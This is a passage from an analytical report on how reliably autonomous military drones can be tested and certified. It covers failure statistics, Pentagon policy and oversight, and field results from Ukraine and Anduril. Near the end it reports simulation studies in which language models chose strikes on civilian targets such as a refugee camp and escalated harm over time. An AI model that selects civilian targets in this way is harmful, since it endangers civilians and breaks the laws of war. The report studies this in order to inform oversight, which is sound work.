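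| 0.9999 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | About 63,000 |

At 20 trials a day, 29,956 trials would take just over four years. Testing to the stricter threshold of one in 50,000 for a city street would take about 20 years.

Testers have to decide beforehand how many errors they will allow. Allowing one error instead of none increases the number of strikes required by more than half, from 29,956 to 47,400. Suppose testers plan an error-free run of 29,956 strikes, but extend the trial to 47,400 after seeing one error. A drone whose true error rate is exactly at the limit can then pass with either no errors in the original run or one in the extended trial, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

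A good drone can also fail the test. One that errs only once in 100,000 strikes is ten times better than required, but still has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 29,956 strikes.

The trials must be independent of one another. If 30 drones attack the same truck on the same afternoon, testers learn much less than they would from 30 independent trials, because every drone sees the same truck in the same light. Testers must also count missed engagements, or a drone could pass by striking only the easiest targets.

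### Lessons from aircraft and cars

Engineers in other fields reached the limits of this method long ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines software whose failure could bring down an airliner. If such software may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, a single computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

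One popular way to seek very low failure rates is to have several teams write the same program separately and have the computers vote on the answer. This produces very low failure rates only if the versions fail independently. Measuring how often they fail together, to the precision required, would take about as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who has seen a program run for a given time without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance that it will run that long again without failing at only about 50 per cent. A drone that has made 29,956 strikes without a wrong engagement, with no other evidence of its reliability, would therefore have roughly a 50 per cent chance of at least one wrong engagement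 in its next 29,956 strikes.

These results concern failure rates far below one in 10,000, so they do not rule out testing a drone for a single task in a fixed setting. An army that fires thousands of cheap drones in training each year could collect 30,000 trials.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmark was the American road death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety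 by test driving alone, and that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

The self-driving car industry has since partly solved this problem by measuring injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, published a comparison with human drivers based on 56.7 million driverless miles. That is too few to establish the death rate, but enough to show a clear reduction in crashes that cause injuries. A military could similarly count near misses, such as wrong identifications that an operator caught in time, but this helps only if near misses and lethal errors have the same causes. An army in peacetime also cannot collect data under the conditions of the next war, as Waymo did on the streets where its cars operate.

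### Why general orders are harder to test

Suppose testers describe each scene for the order "Destroy the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield" by eight features, such as the truck's model, its shade of blue, the weather, the camera angle and the surrounding traffic. If each feature has only five values, there are 390,625 possible scenes. The formula works with a random sample, so the testers don't have to try them all. But the sample has to contain each condition about as often as the drone will meet it in use, and nobody knows how often that will be.

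A perfect test record doesn't show that a drone is reliable enough if the tests left out conditions it will meet in war. If one in 100 wartime strikes takes place in snow, and the drone errs in one in ten of those, its overall error rate is at least one in 1,000. That is ten times the threshold, but testers who ran 29,956 trials without an error, all on dry ground, would not have detected it.

Testers would find it hard even to list the conditions for an order like "keep the airfield safe". A threat could be a truck, a man with a mortar, a small drone or a grass fire, and the right response to each depends on the circumstances. Commanders will also word the order differently, and an orchestrator built on a language model may plan differently for "keep the airfield safe" than for "make sure nothing happens to the planes". Testers would therefore have to sample wordings as well as scenarios.

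Testing takes longer when targets are rare. In the earlier example, 10,000 vehicles pass the airfield in a week and ten of them are targets. At ten strikes a week, 29,956 strikes would take about 57 years. Testers could stage more attacks, but they would then have to measure false alarms separately, because staged targets distort the share of strikes that are wrong. For this order, the recogniser must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless vehicle in 10 million. To show that it meets this limit, testers would have to run it on about 30 million harmless vehicles without a false alarm.

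The enemy makes it hard to treat reliability as a fixed number. In random trials, a paint pattern that fools a drone might turn up once in 100,000 scenes and have almost no effect on the measured error rate. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every ambulance or decoy in the district. Militaries can use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and searches for such weaknesses. Engineers can fix a weakness the team finds, but if it finds none, the testers know only that this team failed in the time it had, and there is no formula for converting that result into a reliability percentage.

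Finally, the 29,956 trials apply to one version of the software. If the developer updates the recogniser every month and the testers manage 20 trials a day, they complete about 600 trials on each version. Even with no errors, that shows a reliability of only about 0.995. A statistician could count some of the old version's trials towards the new one, but how many depends on how much the update changed the drone's behaviour, which is hard to know with a learned model. Two drones with the same version number may also behave differently if they run an agent whose memory changes in use.

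### Cheaper evidence

Simulation is the most obvious way to get more trials. A computer can run the search for the blue truck millions of times, put a bus beside it in half of them, and repeat every scene overnight after an update. A review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require repeated rounds of testing with tools such as digital twins, detailed computer models of a particular system. The Pentagon accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

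Simulated trials are much better at finding errors than at proving that few remain, because they show only how the drone behaves in the simulation. Suppose the testers repeat 299 of the simulated scenes with real vehicles and get the same result each time. By the same formula, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the simulation is wrong in fewer than one scene in 100. The drone could engage wrongly in all of those scenes without the simulation showing it, so even ten million simulated strikes without an error would not establish an error rate as low as one in 10,000.

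Testing parts separately can also save money, because a labelled photograph costs far less than a flight, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials. If wrong engagements can arise at any of five steps and the total may not exceed one in 10,000, each step is allowed one in 50,000. To be 95 per cent confident that all five steps stay within their limits, testers need about 99 per cent confidence in each, or roughly 230,000 clean trials per step. Testers with a large collection of photographs can run that many trials on a recogniser, but hardly on the decision to break off an attack. Separate tests also miss errors in the handovers between steps, such as when an orchestrator makes a new plan and drops the ban on strikes near the clinic.

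For a few limits, engineers can replace sampling with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program obeys a rule in every state it can reach. Suppose a short program compares the drone's position with a map boundary and blocks the warhead from arming outside it. Engineers can prove that no input makes this program let the warhead arm outside the boundary, whatever plan the language model produces. The proof assumes that someone entered the right boundary and that the drone's position is right, although an enemy may jam or fake satellite signals.

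No one can prove that a system will obey the order "Do not strike near civilians", because no one has defined mathematically what a civilian looks like to a camera. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular image will not alter a recogniser's answer. Such a proof does not show that the original answer was right, or that the recogniser would give the same answer for a truck once it was covered by a net.

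A military can also field a drone in stages, starting where an error would do little harm. At first the drone might only record which vehicles it would have struck, while a person makes every actual decision. If 40 drones each recorded 20 such choices a month, they would reach 29,956 in about three years, under real conditions and without a drone killing anyone by mistake. However, somebody has to establish afterwards what each vehicle was, and the people who made the decisions may have been wrong too. An enemy also has little reason to deceive a drone that does not yet attack anything by itself. The results of one stage are therefore weaker evidence about the next than they seem.

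Monitoring after release can catch faults that every earlier test missed, but it is slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose an update or a new enemy trick raises the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The army would need 2,995 strikes, the same number as in the table, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong engagement, and those strikes would include three on average. This assumes that someone notices every wrong engagement. The drone may be destroyed in the attack along with its video, and the dispute over the air strikes in Iraq shows how far a military's own count can differ from what investigators find on the ground.

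No single method provides enough evidence of reliability, but the methods have different weaknesses. Formal proof covers the few limits that engineers can state exactly, simulation finds errors at less expense than live trials, live trials check the simulation, and monitoring reveals conditions that nobody thought to include in the tests. Together, they can justify much more confidence than live trials alone. Experts must judge how much more, and two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

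### Testing for life and certifying in advance

In *Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) argue that a state has a moral duty to rigorously test an AI-enabled weapon's safety and reliability, and to review its ability to comply with the law, before using it. Because such weapons and their surroundings change, testing and review must continue throughout a weapon's life. They add that states have a duty to develop these weapons in ways that do not frighten other states into fielding their own without enough testing, because those weapons could also kill people.

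In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019), an engineer and former Navy pilot, argues that the debate should focus less on "meaningful human control" and more on "meaningful human certification". People make many mistakes under the pressure of combat, so last-second human approval may protect civilians less than thorough testing beforehand. On this view, a state should use an autonomous weapon only after objective tests show that it performs better than people would in similar circumstances.

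One advantage of certification for general orders is that it provides evidence before launch, which is all a commander can rely on if a drone is jammed and cannot reach anyone. But the certificate would have to specify the software version, the kinds of order and the conditions it covers, and it would lose much of its value when any of them changed. It might be realistic to certify a drone to "destroy the blue truck 500 m east of the airfield" in open country, but no trial could provide enough evidence to certify it to "keep the airfield safe" anywhere and against any enemy.

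Davidovic objects that the judgment of developers and testers can be too far removed from a particular strike to explain it. This objection would remain even if a system's certificate were sound.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy has elements of both certification and testing throughout a weapon's life. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software. Verification checks that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks that the system suits its purpose. The Pentagon must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take feasible countermeasures. The evidence must be consistent with the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that could hit a bus needs more evidence than one that could only sink a decoy, though the directive doesn't specify how much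 more.

After an update, developers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not damaged critical safety features. They must also test any new way of operating that the change introduces. These requirements also apply to changes that result from machine learning. The rule is sensible, but repeating old tests cannot reveal a fault in a scene that those tests did not contain.

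For most autonomous weapons, senior officials have to give approval twice:

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

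The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons do not need it at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that attacks a truck the operator has marked;
- weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment;
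- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

These weapons must still undergo testing. The directive as a whole does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles, among other things.

A drone would normally need both approvals if it looks for "the blue truck" by itself, and neither if it is limited to marked trucks. This distinction is reasonable because a general order leaves far more for the machine to get right. But the officials approve a weapon system, and its reliability depends heavily on the order it receives. An approval based on trials with described trucks would provide little support for using the drone against "any enemy vehicle in this sector". The directive partly addresses this by requiring training and doctrine that make the weapon's capabilities and limits clear to commanders and operators. Naming the permitted kinds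 of order in the approval itself would be safer.

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, and the update the White House ordered was still not public in early October 2026. An unreleased revision would be hard for outsiders to detect, but Congress should learn of one sooner because the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The law also requires it to notify Congress of waivers and to report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

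The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg story, a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The new chapter does not exempt any weapon from testing or review, but it suggests that reviewers may soon have to judge systems that start attacks on their own.

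### The Pentagon's test office

The developer of a weapon and the officials who want to field it both have reasons to interpret ambiguous results favourably, so the quality of these reviews depends on who checks the evidence. Congress therefore created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee tests in which ordinary troops use major weapons under realistic conditions, and to report the results.

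On 27 May 2025, according to GAO, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its staff and eliminate functions that duplicated other work or that the law did not require. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the authorised civilian posts initially fell from 126 to 30 and that the list of programmes under oversight shrank from 265 to 173. The armed services still have their own test organisations, so a programme that leaves the list may still be tested, but it loses a check by people outside the service that wants the weapon.

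GAO reviewed the reorganisation at Congress's request and published *Weapon Systems Testing* in June 2026. It found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

Test oversight is thinnest for the weapons that are fielded fastest. The Pentagon has a streamlined route for fielding new equipment, and in 2024 its test office received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of the programmes that use it. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Scanlon. A drone whose developer updates it often needs more testing than a weapon that stays the same for a decade, but it may well take this route.

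Outsiders can also see less of the results. In August 2026 the office took its public annual reports offline, including old ones, so only holders of a Pentagon access card can now read them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the law requires the office to publish these reports online. A defence official said the reason for the removal was that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

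That concern is reasonable for an autonomous drone, because an enemy could learn how to deceive it from a published list of the scenes in which it fails. But it does not explain why the office had to withhold whole reports, including those that had been public for years. The Pentagon could publish the number of trials a weapon completed and the number of errors it made without describing the errors. Anyone could then use the zero-failure formula to calculate the highest reliability those trials could demonstrate under the conditions tested.

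### The review of ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon oversees AI more broadly, including its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to speed up the adoption of AI systems by making them safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The cases GAO selected for closer study included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

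The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the full counts:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
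| Had the office set up a body to oversee the project, or begun to? | Nine yes |
| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | Seven yes |

Every weapon has operational risks, so the six offices that identified some were not necessarily careless, and an office that reports none may not have looked hard enough. The three offices that did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because pre-release tests cannot cover every condition and monitoring is often the only way to discover that an error rate has risen.

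Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that these principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding in the way a Pentagon instruction is. She also said that some of the projects were in early stages, when gaps are easier to excuse. GAO cautioned that ten selected projects cannot show how common any of these answers are across the department. Because the sample includes surveillance and planning tools, it also cannot show what share of autonomous weapons lack monitoring.

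The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill the rest while its parent office was being reorganised. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible AI plan remained unfinished in April. A council where different parts of the department compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said that more collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had in that period.

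These shortages affect the review of autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 provides for a working group to advise the senior officials who approve them. The test office and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which includes the understaffed division, both have seats on it. The officials can still demand 30,000 trials, a validated simulation and a monitoring plan, but they now have fewer independent specialists to tell them whether the evidence is good enough.

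GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

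## How reliable current systems have been measured to be

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon may see test records that the public does not. The public evidence on whether a drone could stay below one wrong engagement in 10,000 strikes comes from press reports, company statements, interviews and academic benchmarks. These sources include figures on how often software recognises vehicles, how often drones hit them, and how often language models choose civilian targets in simulations. They do not appear to include the most important figure, the share of a weapon's strikes that hit something it should not have hit.

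### Recognising targets

The best-known accuracy figures for military image recognition are from 2024 and cover Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

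If the software correctly identifies 60 per cent of tanks, it misses or mislabels four in ten. The widely repeated figures omit its false alarm rate and how common tanks are among the objects it examines, so they can't show how often a strike based on its output would be wrong.

Maven's developers have had more than two years to improve it, so the 2024 figures are out of date. The Pentagon does not seem to have published newer ones.

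More recent information comes mostly from Ukraine and tends to give distances instead of error rates. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on interviews by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that the range at which drones recognise targets had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Russian jammers often protect a radius of only 200 to 300 m, so a drone with a longer range can lock on before it loses its link. But a truck fills far fewer pixels at 1 km than at 300 m, and the range alone doesn't show how often the software identifies it correctly.

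One of the products she describes, from the Ukrainian company ZIR System, is a computer and camera about the size of a bar of soap. Its software recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, tanks and several other classes. It locks on from 1 km away, can follow a vehicle moving at up to 64 km/h and strikes with a precision of roughly 90 cm. These capabilities would not help much with the blue truck, because the software puts a farmer's truck and a truck carrying rockets in the same class, and a drone can hit either with the same precision.

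Bondar lists the causes of lost accuracy in bad conditions but gives no figures. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary and infrared cameras, and dense city streets confuse both software and trained operators. Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. Bondar writes in her summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but in a later chapter she calls them among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition. Both statements could be true if the software detects older tricks but not new ones. Ukrainian engineers retrain their models frequently for this reason, so any accuracy figure would quickly go out of date.

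Ukraine could probably produce such figures. Avengers, a team that builds AI models for analysing drone footage, keeps a set of test images that developers do not use for training. For a particular Russian tank, the set shows it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone netting. The team uses these images to estimate false positives, but CSIS does not report the results. The team also found that small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were much more accurate than one large model. This suggests that a commander should not expect a good score with one camera and altitude to carry over to another.

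CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a network of microphones that covers about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine and recognises drones and cruise missiles by their sound. CSIS doesn't say whether this is the share of alerts that are false, which would make the network very good, or the share of harmless sounds that trigger an alert. In the second case, 10,000 passing cars and tractors would cause 160 false alarms. A false alarm matters little either way, because an alert mainly prompts air-defence crews to switch on a radar and check.

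People's identities are even harder to verify. The American company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine a face-recognition system that the company says draws on 2 billion images from Russian social media. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) notes that the system's overall reliability remains unclear.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced more figures on AI-guided drones than any other war. Most of them describe drones whose operator finds a target and confirms it on the screen, after which software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets*, puts this last part at several hundred metres. Under the American definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous, like one that attacks a truck the commander has marked.

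According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units that used to need eight or nine drones per target can often manage with one or two. These figures are consistent, since a success rate of 12 per cent requires about eight drones per hit on average, and a rate of 75 per cent requires between one and two.

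The size of the improvement is less certain. The report describes it as three- to fourfold, a figure Breaking Defense (2025) repeated when the report came out, but the report's own ranges allow anything from 3.5 to eight times. The starting point is also in dispute. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that manually controlled drones in general succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. If so, a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times.

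All of these figures are people's estimates, not results from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Some of the people CSIS interviewed also sell drones. Still, the improvement is plausible because the software removes known causes of failure. Pilots flying manually lose their link to jamming or behind a hill, and their video may lag by two or three seconds, which is too long to follow a moving car.

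None of these causes involves the choice of target. If an operator marks the farmer's truck by mistake and the software guides the drone into it, the guidance has worked and the mission counts as a hit. A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* credited AI guidance for a strike about 20 km away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, but the guidance would have worked just as well if the target was a decoy.

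A weapon can have a higher hit rate than another and still strike the wrong target more often. Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones of one type after enemy trucks, and 750 hit a vehicle, but 50 of those vehicles belong to civilians. It sends 1,000 of another type, and only 300 hit anything, all of them enemy trucks. The first type has a much higher hit rate, but one in 15 of its hits is a wrong engagement.

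"Hit" is a loose term. Operators told CSIS that they expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank somewhere, but not necessarily at its weakest point. That may be good enough for a tank in a field. If the blue truck is parked beside a clinic, a miss of a few metres could make the strike unlawful even if the choice of target was correct.

*Ukraine drones destroy 80% enemy targets* (DroneXL, 2026) reports the largest published number, 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes recorded by Ukrainian forces in 2025. Nearly a third of them hit enemy personnel, and about 62,000 hit light vehicles. The count includes drones without AI guidance, and a hit rate can't be calculated from it without the number of launches. The strikes on light vehicles are the closest to the blue truck case. Six wrong engagements among them would be about one in 10,000, but to identify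 those six, someone would have to establish who was in each vehicle and what it was carrying, and a video that ends at impact often doesn't show that.

Long-range drones have much lower hit rates, mainly because they have to fly past air defences. Unnamed sources told RBC-Ukraine that 10 to 12 per cent of Ukrainian long-range drones hit their designated targets, compared with 3 to 5 per cent of Russia's Shahed drones (*More effective than Shaheds*, 2026). But the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found a hit rate of 17 per cent for that month, or 28 per cent when it counted only strike drones. During very large attacks the rate had fallen to about 5 per cent of all drones, and on one day in August 2025 it had reached 66 per cent. This 13-fold variation suggests that the rate depends at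 least as much on the size of the attack and the state of the defences as on the drone itself.

Ukraine's interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in the air, have an average success rate of 68 per cent, according to President Zelenskyy (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*). Their targets are uncrewed and fly through airspace that civilian aircraft have left, so an army can accept many failures. The figure reflects missed engagements, in which a Shahed gets through, but doesn't measure how often interceptors engage the wrong target.

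Some weapons used in Ukraine now automate more of the engagement process. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes small groups of drones, typically one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, that run software from the start-up Swarmer. The operator sets a zone and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance video, and the drones decide among themselves which one attacks and when. They also assess the damage, and keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed. One Ukrainian unit had used the software more than 100 times, but the account gives no results. Even 100 uses without a wrong engagement would show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three in 100 uses lead to one.

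Ukraine's defence ministry has also described long-range drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. Near the end of the flight, their software identifies military equipment in live video and adjusts the strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). This recognition only helps the drone hit the target when people have already chosen one. But if the drone may attack any suitable equipment it finds near the planned point, it makes an engagement decision, and its rate of false recognition, which the ministry's account does not include, becomes crucial.

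Most of the drones that reach Russia seem to decide little for themselves. A Russian security source quoted by Janes in September 2026 said that most fly pre-programmed routes to their targets, while people still control some of the drones sent against the most valuable targets. A programmed route is close to an order to strike coordinates. Ukraine's field results are therefore considerable evidence about whether machines can carry out specific orders under jamming, but very little evidence about whether they can carry out general ones.

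### Anduril's test failures

Hit rates also leave out missions that end before any attack. Several products from Anduril, one of the largest new American arms companies, failed in tests in 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported on a Navy exercise that May with uncrewed boats running the company's Lattice software. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that quotes the article, says the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews worked overnight to tow them ashore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but the follow-up report included warnings from four sailors and a statement that company representatives had misguided the military.

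More than a dozen of the 30 boats, or over 40 per cent, shut down, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. This should not be treated as a 40 per cent failure rate per boat. The boats ran the same software and stopped on the same night, so the event is better evidence of a shared fault than of a dozen separate ones. It is also not evidence of how reliably the boats choose targets. A boat that stops when it can't interpret its instructions does less harm than one that guesses, but it is little use to a commander who needed it to guard a harbour.

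The same newspaper reported that an Anduril interceptor, part of a counter-drone system, crashed in August 2025 and started a 22-acre fire. The Daily Upside places the fire in Oregon, while Sherwood News places it in California. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that the company's Altius drones crashed twice in tests that November, once after an 8,000-foot dive.

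Anduril replied that it tests constantly and expects to fail often. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company blamed the boats' problem on a software fault it later fixed, and said the published incidents were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. Palmer Luckey, its founder, dismissed the fire as covering 0.0002 per cent of the test site (TBPN's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025)). For a 22-acre fire, that percentage implies a site of 11 million acres, larger than Switzerland, so the figure is either a mistake or refers to something much larger than a normal test range.

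The company's main point is fair, because engineers run tests to find faults, and a developer that reports no failures has probably tested too gently. Journalists also hear about crashes far more often than about uneventful flights. But the company's reply doesn't include a failure rate either. A spokesperson told Reuters that the crashes were isolated examples across hundreds of tests, which could mean one failure in 50 or one in 400, depending on how many tests there were and how many other failures went unreported.

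One Army brigade flew Anduril's Ghost X helicopter drone on nearly 400 sorties. The company says the brigade performed 300 per cent more effectively against its training opponents than units without the drone. Chomsky's article does not explain how effectiveness was measured, and a reconnaissance drone can help a brigade a great deal without making any engagement decisions. Anduril also won an Army competition for counter-drone fire control in October 2025, after tests that the responsible officer called rigorous and realistic (Ames (2025), in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The result shows that the Army preferred Anduril's system to the competing ones, but not how often the system fails.

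Other companies have had similar trouble. According to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carried a Reuters investigation, an uncrewed boat stalled during a Navy test off California in 2025. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another maker's boat hit it, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the external autonomy software. An orchestrator's instructions would also have to pass through that kind of link between programs.

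### Language models in simulated wars

Software given an order such as "keep the airfield safe" would have to decide what to attack as well as how to reach it. Researchers have tested language models on such choices, but only in simulations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested three models in a simulated air war. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six countries, all played by the same model. Each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were steps short of a strike, such as diplomatic messages and cyber operations. The other 15 were strikes, with five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

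Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |

These averages cover all six countries together, so each simulation offers many chances for an unlawful choice. Six countries with three actions in each of 14 turns can take at most 252 actions. Dividing Gemini's 0.90 civilian strikes by 252 gives about one attack on civilians per 280 actions. The rate per strike must have been higher, because the 252 actions include diplomatic messages.

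The models also chose more harmful strikes as the war went on. In the study, each civilian and dual-use target had an estimated number of civilian deaths, based on similar attacks in the past decade. The average estimate for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. If this also happens in longer operations, a short test would make an orchestrator look safer than it would be after a week of guarding the airfield.

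These numbers are a weak basis for a forecast. Half of the options were strikes, which may have made the models more likely to choose violence, and the study had no human players for comparison. It also used general-purpose models that are now well behind the best ones, and ran only 30 simulations per model. Gemini chose a civilian strike in five of its 30, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 35 per cent. A model that chose no civilian strikes in all 30 could still have a true rate of nearly 10 per cent.

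The result is still a useful warning. The list named the refugee camp as a refugee camp, so misidentification does not explain the strikes on civilian targets. The differences between the models also suggest that the choice of supplier can matter a great deal, though the study established a difference in the number of civilian strikes only between Gemini and Llama.

There seem to be few public tests of whether models obey a given set of rules of engagement, the instructions that tell troops when they may use force. Researchers have studied consistency more closely. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for advice in a simulated military crisis and let them answer in their own words. All five gave substantively different answers when asked again. For most of the models,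 rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the randomness that developers normally build into a model's output.

### Consistency and long tasks

An average success rate does not show whether a system's failures are predictable. An orchestrator that handles 90 per cent of test scenarios correctly may always fail in the same ones, which commanders could avoid. It may instead fail at random, which would give it only about a 35 per cent chance of handling ten scenarios in a row correctly.

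In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in the task or its surroundings, whether its failures can be predicted, and how bad those failures are. They tested 14 models on two sets of civilian tasks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Although the tasks did not involve weapons, the finding weakens the common argument that a general rise in AI performance will solve the reliability problem for military use as well.

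METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. It calls this the model's time horizon and measures it by how long a skilled person would need for the task. The horizon shortens quickly as the required success rate rises. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes, about one-eleventh as long, at 80 per cent.

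Newer models do much better. By May 2026 METR had estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent success rate at a task length of 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The older model is still useful here because METR published both of that model's figures together.

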